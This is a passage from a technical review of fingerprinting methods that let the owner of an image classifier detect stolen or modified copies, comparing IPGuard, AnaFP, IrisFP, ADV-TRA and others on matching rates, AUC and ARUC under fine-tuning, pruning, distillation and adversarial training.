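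Some of the eighty independent models were poor classifiers, which makes them a less demanding test than eighty good ones would be. On CIFAR-10, the LeNet-5 networks were 64 to 67 per cent accurate and the random forests about 40 per cent. A competitor would be unlikely to sell either. The 50 networks with the target's architecture are the most relevant comparison, followed by the VGG16 networks, which at 93 to 94 per cent were more accurate than the target.

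### Matching rates

The table shows the share of the 100 probes that each model labeled the same way as the target. For independent models, it shows the highest share in the group.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, last layer or all layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last layer reset, only that layer trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last layer reset, all layers trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
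| Weights pruned, every level measured | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Filters pruned, heaviest level | 0.71 (7/16) | 0.99 (5/16) | 0.90 (3/16) |
| Same architecture, trained from scratch | ≤ 0.09 | ≤ 0.02 | – |
| Other neural networks | ≤ 0.03 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Random forests | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

Any threshold above 0.09 and up to 0.71 would have classified all 95 CIFAR-10 models correctly. The range was wider for the other two collections.

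The 50 networks with the target's architecture were about as accurate as the target, so they must have agreed with it on most ordinary images. But they agreed with it on at most 9 per cent of the probes, less than the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. This is probably because they still gave most probes the class of the original photograph.

Filter pruning was the only modification that changed many labels. On CIFAR-10, the model kept every label with up to 3/16 of its filters removed. The matching rate then fell to 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.71 as the share removed rose from 4/16 to 7/16. Accuracy fell much less, and was 89 per cent at both 5/16 and 6/16 even though nine more labels were lost at 6/16. Removing 40 per cent of the individual weights changed no labels.

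Cao and colleagues conclude that filter pruning changes the decision boundary more than the other modifications do. The results fit that conclusion, but every pruned copy was also retrained, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pruning from the effect of retraining. The measurements on Laya showed that such retraining can move labels in either direction.

A later test supports the result for fine-tuning. *NaturalFinger* (2023) compared several fingerprinting methods, including IPGuard, on CIFAR-10. For every method except MetaFinger, the derived model's matching rate exceeded a comparable independent model's by more than 95 percentage points after every kind of fine-tuning tested.

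### The area under the robustness-uniqueness curves

The AUC does not measure the size of the gap between derived and independent models, so Cao and colleagues introduced a metric that is higher when the gap is wider.

For any threshold τ between 0 and 1, let R(τ) be the share of derived models whose matching rate is at least τ, and U(τ) the share of independent models whose rate is below τ. These are robustness and uniqueness at that threshold. Raising τ lowers R and raises U. The area under the robustness-uniqueness curves, or ARUC, is the area under whichever of the two is lower:

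ARUC = ∫₀¹ min{R(τ), U(τ)} dτ.

Suppose two derived models have matching rates of 1.0 and 0.6, and two independent models have rates of 0.2 and 0. At thresholds up to 0.2, the test wrongly flags one of the two independent models as derived, so the lower curve is at 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the test makes no mistakes and the lower curve is at 1. Above 0.6, it misses one of the two derived models and the lower curve returns to 0.5. The area under the lower curve is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

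If every derived model scores above every independent one, the ARUC equals the average matching rate of the derived models minus that of the independent models. In the example, this gives the same number, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

IPGuard's ARUC was 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the derived models had an average matching rate of 0.97, so the independent models must have averaged about 0.03.

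Because the ARUC is a difference between averages, it depends on which models the experimenters include. Without the three most heavily pruned copies, the CIFAR-10 score would have been about 0.97 for the same probes. Adding more random forests would also have raised the score, since they matched none of the probes. ARUCs from experiments with different sets of suspects are therefore hard to compare.

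### What happens as k rises

Raising k makes both derived and independent models more likely to match the target. Independent models match more often because the search has to add more of the features that raise the target's score for j in order to give j a larger lead. Other networks trained on the same task may respond to some of those features.

The two effects occur at different rates. Suppose that at a very small k, derived models match 60 per cent of the probes and independent models match 1 per cent, a difference of 59 points. Raising k might increase these figures to 95 and 3 per cent, a difference of 92 points. The derived models' match rate can then rise by at most 5 more points. If a further increase in k takes it to 100 per cent but takes the independent models' rate to 20, the difference shrinks to 80 points. These numbers are invented, but Cao and colleagues found this pattern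 on both CIFAR collections, where the ARUC first rose with k and then fell.

On ImageNet the ARUC had not started to fall even when k reached 200. With a gap of 200 logits, the runner-up's softmax probability is practically zero. IPGuard's probes, usually described as "near the boundary", therefore do not always have a small logit margin. They can still be near the boundary in pixel distance if the logits change steeply there.

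Carlini and Wagner had already tested the effect of a larger margin by training two networks on separate halves of MNIST and making adversarial examples for one of them. The share that also fooled the other network rose steadily as the margin parameter went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100 per cent. An owner using probes with margins that wide would have wrongly identified the second network as derived from the first.

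But *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested adversarial examples against commercial image-recognition services from Amazon and Baidu, and found that a larger margin on the experimenters' own networks did not reliably make the examples more likely to fool the services. These services probably differ from the experimenters' networks much more than two small digit classifiers trained on similar data differ from each other. If so, how much a large k increases an independent model's matches with the target depends on how closely the two models resemble each other, and an owner cannot work that out from the target alone.

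### Other probes on the same copies

Cao and colleagues also tested probes made by three existing methods for producing adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, raising or lowering each one to make the chosen label more likely. The iterative version takes many steps of 1/255 and stops as soon as the label changes, so its probes land just across the boundary. The third method is Carlini and Wagner's. The table compares all four methods on CIFAR-10.

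| How the probes were made | Lowest rate, derived models | Highest rate, independent models | ARUC | Time for 100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 5 seconds |
| Many small steps | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 11 seconds |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 5.6 hours |
| IPGuard | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 38 seconds |

The results for the iterative probes show why Cao and colleagues distrust the AUC. The AUC was 1 because all 15 derived models scored above all 80 independent ones, but the lowest derived score was only 0.09, and a slightly heavier modification could have eliminated the gap. These probes excluded independent models very well, but their labels changed easily when a model was modified, as one would expect with margins close to zero.

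Single-step probes had the opposite problem on CIFAR-10. Most of their labels survived in the derived models, but one VGG16 network trained from scratch also matched 78 per cent of them, a higher share than two of the pruned copies did.

On ImageNet, after fine-tuning of all layers, the copy gave the target's label on only 13 per cent of the single-step probes, while an independent VGG16 network did so on 32 per cent. Any threshold low enough to detect the copy would also have flagged the independent network. The copy's accuracy had risen from 75 to 76 per cent, so fine-tuning had not badly damaged it.

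That copy kept 13 per cent of the labels on single-step probes, 39 per cent on iterative probes and 100 per cent on IPGuard's. The change to the weights was the same in all three cases, so a statement such as "fine-tuning preserves labels" means little unless it specifies the inputs.

Carlini and Wagner's probes performed almost exactly as well as IPGuard's on all three datasets, although on CIFAR-100 they changed the images only half as much on average. Both methods have a margin parameter, which the gradient sign methods lack. This suggests that controlling the margin matters more than minimizing the change to the image. But IPGuard was about 530 times faster than Carlini and Wagner's method on CIFAR-10 and 16 times faster on ImageNet, where it still needed about two hours to make 100 probes.

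### Limits of the design

All the fine-tuning and retraining used the original training data, which should change the logits less than new data would. Someone who steals a model will often have different data, so the perfect matching rates after fine-tuning were measured in a favourable case. They also come from very few models, because Cao and colleagues made only one copy per target for each kind of fine-tuning and partial retraining.

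The choice of k also favours IPGuard. For each collection, Cao and colleagues reported results for the k that gave the highest ARUC on those same suspects. An owner has to choose k before seeing the suspect, but could choose it using one set of derived and independent models and check it on another. That would have been a fairer test here too. The reported scores are therefore best cases, although the gaps are so wide that a slightly worse k would probably still have separated the groups.

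The ImageNet results need the most caution. None of the ten independent models had the target's architecture, although on CIFAR-10 the networks with the same architecture came closest to a false match. Ten correct rejections are also too few to estimate reliably how often the test would wrongly match an independent model. For the derived models, Cao and colleagues list accuracies for copies with 40 and 50 per cent of their weights removed, both within the permitted accuracy loss, but give matching rates only up to 30 per cent.

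The independent models also don't cover the case where two models are derived from the same public model. Each CIFAR control started training from its own random weights, so the controls' low matching rates do not apply to that case.

Resetting the last layer in this experiment kept the same list of classes, so the suspect could still give the target's labels. In *UniReFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider someone who keeps most of a stolen classifier but replaces its output layer to do a different job, such as outlining objects in a picture. The new model no longer returns the original labels, so they propose comparing the two models by which kinds of object their outputs indicate are present.

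Cao and colleagues did not test quantisation. The margin guarantee gives some reason to expect probes with a large k to survive 8-bit rounding, which usually moves logits only a little. But in Kiselev's digit classifier, rounding shifted the boundary in many places without changing a single test label, so the fine-tuning result does not establish whether the probes' labels would survive quantisation.

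They also left out distillation and other ways of copying a model through its outputs, though they say distillation might be used to evade IPGuard. They expect an arms race lasting until stealing and disguising a model costs more than training a new one. Lukas and colleagues found that networks trained on a target's outputs matched the target on an average of 17.6 per cent of IPGuard's probes, barely more than the 16.3 per cent for independent networks. Geng and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.675 for IPGuard on CIFAR-10 in their IrisFP tests, which mixed distilled copies with several other kinds.

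## Experiments on where to place probe inputs

IPGuard requires every probe to have the same minimum margin, k. The best value differs between images because fine-tuning shifts the logits of some images more than others, and independent networks classify some images with higher confidence than others. Researchers have since tried to set the margin separately for each probe, or to combine several inputs so that one changed label matters less.

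### An interval for each probe

In AnaFP, Yang and colleagues calculate how far past the target's boundary each probe should lie. They start from a training image, called the anchor, that the target labels correctly by a wide margin (at least 8 in the image experiments). They then use Carlini and Wagner's method to search for the smallest change to the anchor that alters the target's label. The size of that change, d, is the anchor's boundary distance.

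A probe at this point would have almost no margin, so AnaFP multiplies the change by a stretch factor t > 1 and adds the result to the anchor. The probe then lies a distance td from the anchor and (t − 1)d past the boundary.

The lower limit on t protects the label in derived models. Let e be the most that any logit moves at the probe in any of them. By the margin guarantee, the label survives if its margin exceeds 2e. The shortest path from the anchor meets the boundary at a right angle, which is the direction in which the margin rises fastest. If c is the rate of that rise at the boundary, the probe's margin is about c(t − 1)d. Setting this above 2e gives

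t > 1 + 2e/(cd).

The upper limit concerns independent models, which should still give the probe the anchor's original label. Let m be the smallest margin that any independent model has for that label at the anchor. Let L be the most that an independent model's list of logits, treated as a point in space, can move per unit of change in the image. Between the anchor and the probe, no logit moves by more than Ltd, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Ltd. The original label survives if m is larger than that, which gives

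t < m/(2Ld).

Suppose e = 0.5, c = 4, d = 0.5, m = 6 and L = 3. The lower limit is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the upper limit is 6/3 = 2. At t = 1.75, the target's margin is about 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, and a derived model can remove at most 1.0 of it. An independent model starts with a margin of at least 6 and loses at most 5.25.

If a heavier modification doubles e to 1, the lower limit rises to 2, which is also the upper limit, so no t satisfies both. The owner then has to discard the anchor.

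Multiplying both limits by d shows which anchors are usable. An interval exists only if

d + 2e/c < m/(2L).

In the example, the probe must be more than 0.75 but less than 1 unit from the anchor. The best anchors are therefore images that lie unusually close to the target's boundary but are classified confidently by independent models.

The value of e depends on the probe's position, which depends on t. AnaFP therefore tries 500 values of t between 1 and the upper limit and measures e at each one. From the values that satisfy both limits, it picks the one farthest from its nearer limit. In the example, that value would be close to 1.75 if e were the same everywhere.

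### Why the interval is not a guarantee

The interval would come close to a guarantee if the owner knew e, m and L for every possible derived and independent model. Yang and colleagues instead estimate them from 12 surrogate models that they train for this purpose. Six are fine-tuned or distilled copies of the target, and six are independent. The independent surrogates for CIFAR-10 have only two architectures. A suspect can have larger logit shifts, smaller margins or steeper scores than any surrogate.

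Even the worst values among the surrogates are often too strict to leave a usable interval, so AnaFP replaces them with quantiles. On CIFAR-10 it uses the median m and the median L but keeps the largest e. Suppose the six independent surrogates have margins of 2, 4, 5.5, 6.5, 7 and 8 at an anchor. The median is 6, which gives the upper limit of 2 in the example. The smallest margin, 2, would give an upper limit of 0.67, which no stretched probe could satisfy. Using the median makes the probe possible, but the calculation no longer guarantees that the three surrogates with margins below 6 will give the original label, though they still may.

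The derivation also has problems that better estimates would not fix. The formula for the target's margin assumes that the margin keeps rising at the same rate beyond the boundary. An owner could avoid that assumption by measuring the target's margin at the finished probe. AnaFP also estimates L only between the anchor and the boundary, although the probe lies beyond the boundary.

The proof of the lower limit compares the new label only with the old one, so a third class can still score higher than both. Suppose the target scores a probe 5.0 for dog, 3.5 for cat and 4.9 for horse, and the anchor was a cat. With e = 0.5, dog must still score higher than cat, but a derived model could score dog 4.5 and horse 5.4.

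The upper limit is stricter than necessary. It assumes the gap between two logits can change by up to twice the distance the logits move, but according to the theory section, the gap can change by at most √2 times that distance. Using √2 would raise the upper limit in the example from 2 to about 2.8. AnaFP may therefore discard some anchors that would have made safe probes.

### Strict limits leave too few probes

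Yang and colleagues varied the quantiles to see how strict the limits should be. In the first row below, about 90 per cent of independent surrogates exceed the margin limit and about 90 per cent stay below the steepness limit. Each later row uses looser limits. They kept the largest e throughout because its quantile had a negligible effect.

| Quantile for m / for L | Valid probes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
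| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The two strictest settings produced no probes, so the limits could not have given anything close to a worst-case guarantee in this experiment. The AUC peaked at 0.959 and fell to 0.896 at the loosest setting, where many probes no longer distinguished the two groups well.

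The strictest setting that produced any probes yielded 11 and had the lowest AUC, 0.848. Those probes may have been the best individually, but 11 probes allow only 12 possible matching rates, so many models tie or nearly tie. The experiment varied the number and quality of the probes together. Comparing equal numbers of probes from each setting would have separated the two effects.

Yang and colleagues say that every setting from 0.5/0.5 onward has an AUC above 0.950, but in their table only three of those five settings do. They advise starting with strict quantiles and loosening them until 20 to 100 probes remain. This advice still fits the results, and an owner can follow it without having seen the suspect model.

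The choice of anchor matters at least as much as the quantiles. On CIFAR-10, anchors with a target margin below 2.5 produced no valid probes. Anchors with margins between 2.5 and 5 produced three, with an AUC of 0.791, and anchors with larger margins produced 57, with an AUC of 0.958. Images that the target classifies confidently tend to be easy for independent models too, so m is larger.

Results stabilised at about six surrogate models per group and didn't seem to depend heavily on their variety. The AUC was still 0.912 when all the derived surrogates were fine-tuned copies and all the independent ones had the target's architecture.

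### Position in the interval, or having an interval at all

To test the stretch factor t, Yang and colleagues compared AnaFP with five variants. Two kept the same anchors but chose the valid t nearest the lower limit in one case and the upper limit in the other, and both scored slightly worse than AnaFP. A third variant, closer to IPGuard, adjusted t so that every probe had the same gap between its two highest probabilities. It scored worse than the first two. The last two variants set t to exactly one of the limits without checking the other, and they scored lowest.

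The first three results suggest that the exact position inside the interval matters less than whether an interval exists. Unlike both near-limit variants, the fixed-gap variant kept unsuitable anchors, so its lower score could come from those anchors, from the uniform gap, or from both. A fairer test would have used AnaFP's anchors for the fixed-gap variant.

AnaFP responds to logit shifts of up to e, whatever modification causes them. It detects fine-tuned models much better than distilled ones, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10, even though its surrogates include distilled models. Finding the probes took about 33 minutes for a ResNet-18, compared with about one minute for IPGuard. The 33 minutes cover choosing anchors, finding the smallest changes and searching for t, but not training the surrogates.

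*MarginFinger* (Liu and Zhong, 2024) uses no surrogates. It trains a generator to produce new images of a requested class, along with a second network trained to distinguish those images from real ones. An extra term in the training objective, the margin loss, controls how far the images lie from the target's boundary. Like IPGuard's k, this distance guards against the small boundary shifts that fine-tuning and pruning cause. But without independent models for comparison, the owner cannot tell at what distance independent models would start to match too.

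The tests included distilled, fine-tuned and pruned copies. MarginFinger's ARUC was 0.186 on CIFAR-10 and 0.153 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Both scores were at least four times the best earlier method's, but they still leave very little room for choosing a threshold. In a later paper, *Misclassification-driven Fingerprinting for DNNs Using Frequency-aware GANs*, Liu and Zhong note that generating images near the boundary can reduce their quality. They instead change the frequency components of ordinary images, the fine and coarse patterns that make up a picture.

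### Probes where many classes nearly tie

The methods so far place each probe near the boundary between two classes. In IrisFP, Geng and colleagues place it where one class has a slightly higher probability than the others, which are all nearly equal. With C classes, they adjust the image's pixels to bring the target's output close to a probability of 1/C + τ for the top class and an equal share of the rest for each other class. They also penalize large changes to the image.

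For CIFAR-10, C is 10 and τ is 0.2, so the leading class gets a probability of 30 per cent and each of the other nine gets about 7.8 per cent. The logit margin is the natural logarithm of 30/7.8, or about 1.35. If the leading class still had 30 per cent but another class had 28 and the other eight shared the remaining 42, the margin would be only 0.07. For a given probability of the leading class, an even split among the others gives the largest margin. Geng and colleagues argue that the even split makes a probe more robust without moving it deep into its class.

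The even split makes the label less stable, since any of the nine rivals can overtake the leader. If each logit shifted by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a margin of 1.35 would fail about 3 per cent of the time against one rival and about 15 per cent of the time against nine. When all the classes tie exactly, labels change so easily that other researchers use such inputs to detect tampering. The lead τ is meant to keep labels from changing this easily. In tests with different values of τ, both small and large leads lowered the AUC slightly.

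IrisFP then makes several slightly altered versions of each probe and randomly chooses a leading class for each version. The target might label five almost identical pictures dog, truck, frog, ship and dog. An independent network will probably give most of them the same label, so it can match only one or two of the target's labels. Grouping the probes therefore reduces chance matches by independent models, but it doesn't help when the target is modified.

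Next, IrisFP tests every group on nine independent models and nine copies of the target. Three of the copies are fine-tuned, three are distilled, and three are adversarially trained, meaning they are trained further on adversarial examples with their correct labels. IrisFP keeps the groups with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average matching rates of copies and independent models, divided by the typical spread of those rates.

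Suppose the copies match 90 per cent of a group on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the independent models match 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20. Cohen's d is 0.7/0.158, or about 4.4. Each group has its own threshold, set the same number of standard deviations from both averages. Here the threshold is 67 per cent, 2.3 standard deviations from each average, so a suspect has to match at least four of the five pictures. The final score is the share of groups that the suspect matches.

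Geng and colleagues tested the parts of IrisFP separately on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 as the target.

| Version of IrisFP | AUC |
|---|---|
| Near-tie probes alone | 0.691 |
| Near-tie probes, selected on reference models | 0.748 |
| Groups of probes, selected, with one threshold for all | 0.812 |
| Groups of probes, selected, with a threshold for each | 0.893 |

The near-tie placement alone scored barely higher than IPGuard's 0.675 in the same tests, and the difference was smaller than the variation in IPGuard's score between runs. Almost all of IrisFP's advantage came from grouping, selection and separate thresholds. Selection and separate thresholds require reference models.

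Adding reference models raised the AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.792 with one copy and one independent model to 0.918 with twelve of each. Most of the gain came by six of each. With 200 queries in total, 40 groups of five scored 0.916, compared with 0.842 for 10 groups of twenty and 0.872 for 100 groups of two.

The reference copies determine which label changes IrisFP can handle. The owner checks groups of probe inputs on copies made by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, so selection favours groups that survive those procedures. The suspect models in the test had different random seeds, but half of the derived and distilled ones were made with the same three procedures. The score would probably be lower for a kind of modification that the reference copies don't include.

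### A line of inputs across the boundary

An owner can also use probes at many distances from the boundary instead of searching for the best single distance. *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with ADV-TRA, a method that moves an image step by step toward another class and keeps every intermediate image as a probe. The method uses smaller steps near the boundary, adjusts their sizes so that the label changes at a chosen step, and repeats the sizes in reverse order after crossing it. About half the probes therefore lie on each side of the boundary, and they are closest together near it.

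Suppose the target labels eight such pictures cat, cat, cat, cat, dog, dog, dog, dog. Fine-tuning moves the boundary slightly, and the resulting suspect model labels the fifth picture cat. A single probe there would no longer match, but the suspect still matches the target on seven of the eight pictures. It also matches on seven if the boundary moves the other way and it labels the fourth picture dog. ADV-TRA therefore tolerates small boundary shifts in either direction.

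One crossing cannot rule out an independent model, because a model that labels all eight pictures "cat" still matches half of them. ADV-TRA therefore continues from the last dog picture toward a third class, then a fourth, and so on. An independent model that labelled every picture "cat" through ten crossings would match only about 5 per cent of them. Connecting the crossings also guards against a false match when two separately trained networks have similar boundaries in one place.

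Xu and colleagues count a series of pictures as a match if the suspect changes fewer than half of the target's labels. They describe this threshold as equivalent to guessing, but with ten classes random guessing would change about 90 per cent of them. The threshold still suited their CIFAR-10 models. Fine-tuned copies changed 4 to 6 per cent of the labels on average, and the worst adversarially trained copies changed 39 per cent. Networks trained from new random weights, with the target's architecture and training data, changed 71 per cent.

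The method is weaker when a modification moves the boundary far. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues reset a copy's last layer and trained the whole network for 50 epochs. Only 29 per cent of the series still matched, though independent models matched on at most 14 per cent. Pruning 90 per cent of the weights made the match rates of copies and independent models overlap, but it also badly damaged the copy's accuracy.

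### Probes for distilled copies

Distillation is harder to handle because the student starts with new weights, so its boundary can differ from the teacher's almost anywhere. Two methods look for something the student still learns from the teacher.

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a single pattern of pixel changes that alters the target's label on most images. The pattern can do this only if it pushes images in a direction in which the target's boundary is close almost everywhere. A student's boundary may also be close in that direction, even if it differs from the target's at individual points.

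The owner groups the training images into 100 clusters, takes one image from each, and runs the suspect model on each image with and without the pattern. An encoder network then compares the suspect's outputs with the target's. Peng and colleagues trained the encoder on five distilled and five independent models. On CIFAR-10, distilled copies had an average similarity of about 0.99 to the target, while independent models averaged between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the architecture.

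Peng and colleagues tested whether the universal pattern mattered by replacing it with a separate small change for each image and training the encoder in the same way. The distilled and independent models became harder to tell apart, which suggests that the pattern itself, not only the encoder, contributed to the improvement. The method normally needs the suspect model's probabilities, but when the suspect returned only the confidence for its top class, the gap between distilled and independent models narrowed without disappearing.

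They also modified the distilled copies of a clothing classifier by fine-tuning them, pruning 20 to 60 per cent of their weights, or rounding their weights to 8 bits. Similarity stayed above 0.88 in every case, far above the averages for independent models. Similarity compares probabilities, so this result does not give the share of labels that survived. It also applies only to modified distilled copies, not to modified copies of the target's own weights.

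Lukas and colleagues select adversarial examples that transfer to distilled models but not to independent ones, and call them conferrable. They trained several models of each kind and scored every candidate by

(share of distilled models that match) × (1 − share of independent models that match).

If 90 per cent of the distilled models and 20 per cent of the independent ones match the target, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Lukas and colleagues kept only candidates that scored at least 0.95, so at least 95 per cent of the distilled models had to match the target and at most 5 per cent of the independent ones could. The search for candidates also uses the trained models, changing the pixels in whichever direction raises the score.

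Despite the label changes that distillation causes, the selected probes detected distilled copies with an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. Peng and colleagues object that the method can require training up to 30 models. Geng and colleagues add that probes chosen because they transfer to derived models can also transfer to independent ones, which causes false alarms.

The probes failed against a copy that was adversarially trained from scratch. Adversarial training teaches a network to give slightly altered images their original labels, but a conferrable probe works only if the copy gives the altered image the same wrong label as the target does.

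## Re-tests: why later studies find weaker separation

When Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard, every fine-tuned copy gave the target's label on all 100 probes, and no independent model matched it on more than 9. Other researchers later ran IPGuard on their own models and mostly found weaker separation. Yang and colleagues, who developed AnaFP, measured an AUC of 0.741 for fine-tuned CIFAR-10 copies, so an independent model outscored a copy roughly one time in four. Geng and colleagues, who developed IrisFP, tested six kinds of copy and measured an AUC of 0.675 for ResNet-18 and 0.821 for MobileNet-V2, a smaller network.

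The results of two other re-tests differ even more sharply. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) fine-tuned public ImageNet networks and set IPGuard's threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of unrelated models. IPGuard recognised 92.3 per cent of the copies in which only the last layer had changed, but 0.5 per cent of those in which all layers had changed. Godinot and colleagues tested IPGuard on a set of CIFAR-10 models at the same false-alarm rate, and it recognised every fine-tuned copy.

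All four papers introduce their own method and compare it with IPGuard, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. The re-tests are also not fully independent, because the same four people wrote the AnaFP and IrisFP papers, and Le Merrer co-wrote the other two.

### How the tests differed

The table compares the original CIFAR-10 experiment with the three re-tests that found weak results.

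| | Cao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Geng and colleagues | Maho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 | 35 ImageNet networks |
| Fine-tuning data | Target's training data | Not stated | Not stated | ImageNet validation images |
| Fine-tuned copies | 2 | 20 | 20 per target | About 70 in all |
| Independent models | 80 | 120 | 120 | About 1,050 per target |
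| Probes | 100 | Not stated | 200 | 100 |
| Margin k | Best value for these suspects | Not stated | Not stated | Different search method |

Stronger fine-tuning is probably part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 copies for 200 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.01. Cao and colleagues give neither figure when they describe their modifications, but they used data that the target already classified well. In the watermark experiment described earlier, one epoch at a rate of 0.001 moved a CIFAR-10 network seven times as far as one epoch at 0.0001. Yang and colleagues' initial rate was ten times the higher of those two rates.

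Other results from Yang and colleagues support this. On MNIST, where they fine-tuned a fully connected network for only 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, IPGuard's AUC was 0.983. The network and images were also different, so this comparison is only suggestive. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard's AUC was 0.999 when they removed 10 to 90 per cent of the weights without retraining, but 0.671 when they fine-tuned after pruning. The fine-tuning evidently lowered the AUC more than the pruning did. Yet Cao and colleagues also retrained their pruned copies, and these kept every label after 40 per cent of their individual weights were removed.

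Smaller margins could produce the same pattern. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues state which k they used for IPGuard, and a value from the original paper might not suit another network. If network A's logits are exactly twice network B's, both give every input the same label, but a k of 10 on A is equivalent to a k of 5 on B. Over five runs, IPGuard's AUC for fine-tuned copies had a standard deviation of 0.113, compared with 0.008 for AnaFP, so something that changed between runs, perhaps the choice of probes, had a large effect on IPGuard's AUC.

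The margin is an even bigger problem in the ImageNet re-test. Maho and colleagues replaced IPGuard's search with Boundary Projection, a faster method that looks for very small changes to an image, so its probes probably lie just across the boundary, with hardly any margin. In the original ImageNet experiment, one fully fine-tuned copy kept the labels on all of IPGuard's probes but on only 39 per cent of probes that lay just past the boundary. The 0.5 per cent figure may therefore reflect the substitute search more than IPGuard itself.

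Across three image collections, Cao and colleagues trained all layers of six copies, half of them after resetting the last layer, and each copy outscored every independent model. If the true AUC were 0.741, at most 74.1 per cent of copies could do that, and the chance of six in a row would be at most 0.741⁶, or about one in six. Luck could therefore explain the result with so few copies, but the margins were not narrow, as five copies matched on every probe and the sixth on 99 of 100.

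Weak controls do not explain the original result either, because the separation would still have been perfect without the 20 poor classifiers among the 80 independent CIFAR-10 models. The ten modern convolutional architectures that Yang and colleagues used might match more often, especially with a large k, but nobody compared the two sets of controls on the same probes.

None of the re-tests reports IPGuard's results for several learning rates or several values of k on one target. Stronger fine-tuning and unsuitable margins remain the two best explanations until someone varies both settings, and they may well act together.

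### Results by modification

Yang and colleagues tested seven methods on the same CIFAR-10 target. The suspects were 120 independent networks and 120 derived or distilled ones, with 20 for each of six modifications. The table gives the AUC for each modification. "Misclassified images" are natural images that the target gets wrong. GMFIP trains a generator to produce probes without using adversarial examples.

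| Method | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Adversarial training | Noise, then fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.756 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| ADV-TRA | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.660 | 0.742 | 0.895 | 0.857 |
| Universal pattern | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.679 | 0.783 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Misclassified images | 0.999 | 0.848 | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
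| GMFIP | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.591 | 0.711 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.559 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| MarginFinger | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.554 | 0.672 | 0.586 | 0.638 |

Every method recognises the pruned copies, so that column does not help an owner choose between them, but it raises every method's overall score. IPGuard averages 0.71 across all six results and 0.65 without pruning. Pruned copies were harder to recognise on CIFAR-100, where IPGuard scored 0.845 and AnaFP 0.963.

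The methods differ far more on fine-tuned copies, with AUCs from 0.658 to 0.979. AnaFP's lead is large, but its surrogate models included fine-tuned and distilled copies, while IPGuard used none. AnaFP also did well on adversarially trained copies, which were not among its surrogates, so familiarity with the modification cannot fully explain its lead.

### Why distillation is hard to detect

A distilled student never sees the probes, which are altered images, so its training does not directly require it to copy the teacher's boundary near them. Peng and colleagues make the related argument that an adversarial example captures the direction of the boundary only in its own neighbourhood, and that this local shape can change during copying.

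The distillation recipe may have made students harder to trace. Distillation often divides the teacher's logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits for a photograph are 10 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse. At a temperature of 1, the student is trained on probabilities of 99.9, 0.09 and 0.01 per cent, which is little more than the label "cat". At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 78, 14 and 8 per cent, so the student can learn much more about how the teacher ranks the other classes. Yang and colleagues used a temperature of 1. A higher one might pass on more of the boundary and make students easier to trace, but they did not test this.

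An AUC of 0.756 has limited practical use. At the threshold that Yang and colleagues report for distilled models, AnaFP detected 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flagged 22 per cent of independent models. IPGuard detected 58 per cent of distilled models and wrongly flagged 46 per cent of independent ones. On CIFAR-100, no method's AUC for distilled models exceeded 0.6.

### Adversarial training and scores below 0.5

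Many probes lie near the parts of the decision boundary that adversarial training moves. The copy learns to keep the same label over a larger area around each training image, which pushes the boundary outward. If a probe is a photograph of a cat, altered so that the target labels it "dog", the boundary can move past it. The copy then labels the probe "cat", as most independent models do.

An independent model may match the target more reliably than adversarially trained copies do, because small alterations that fool the target sometimes fool other ordinary networks too. Suppose three adversarially trained copies match the target on 1, 2 and 6 per cent of the probes, and three independent models match it on 4, 5 and 8 per cent. If each copy is paired with each independent model, the copy scores higher in only two of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 2/9, or 0.22. An AUC below 0.5 means that copies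 tend to match the target less often than independent models do.

Geng and colleagues found several such cases with ResNet-18 targets. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.025 for ADV-TRA and 0.346 for the universal pattern. On MNIST, the AUC was 0.067 for IPGuard and 0.946 for the universal pattern. The effect therefore depends on the images as well as the method.

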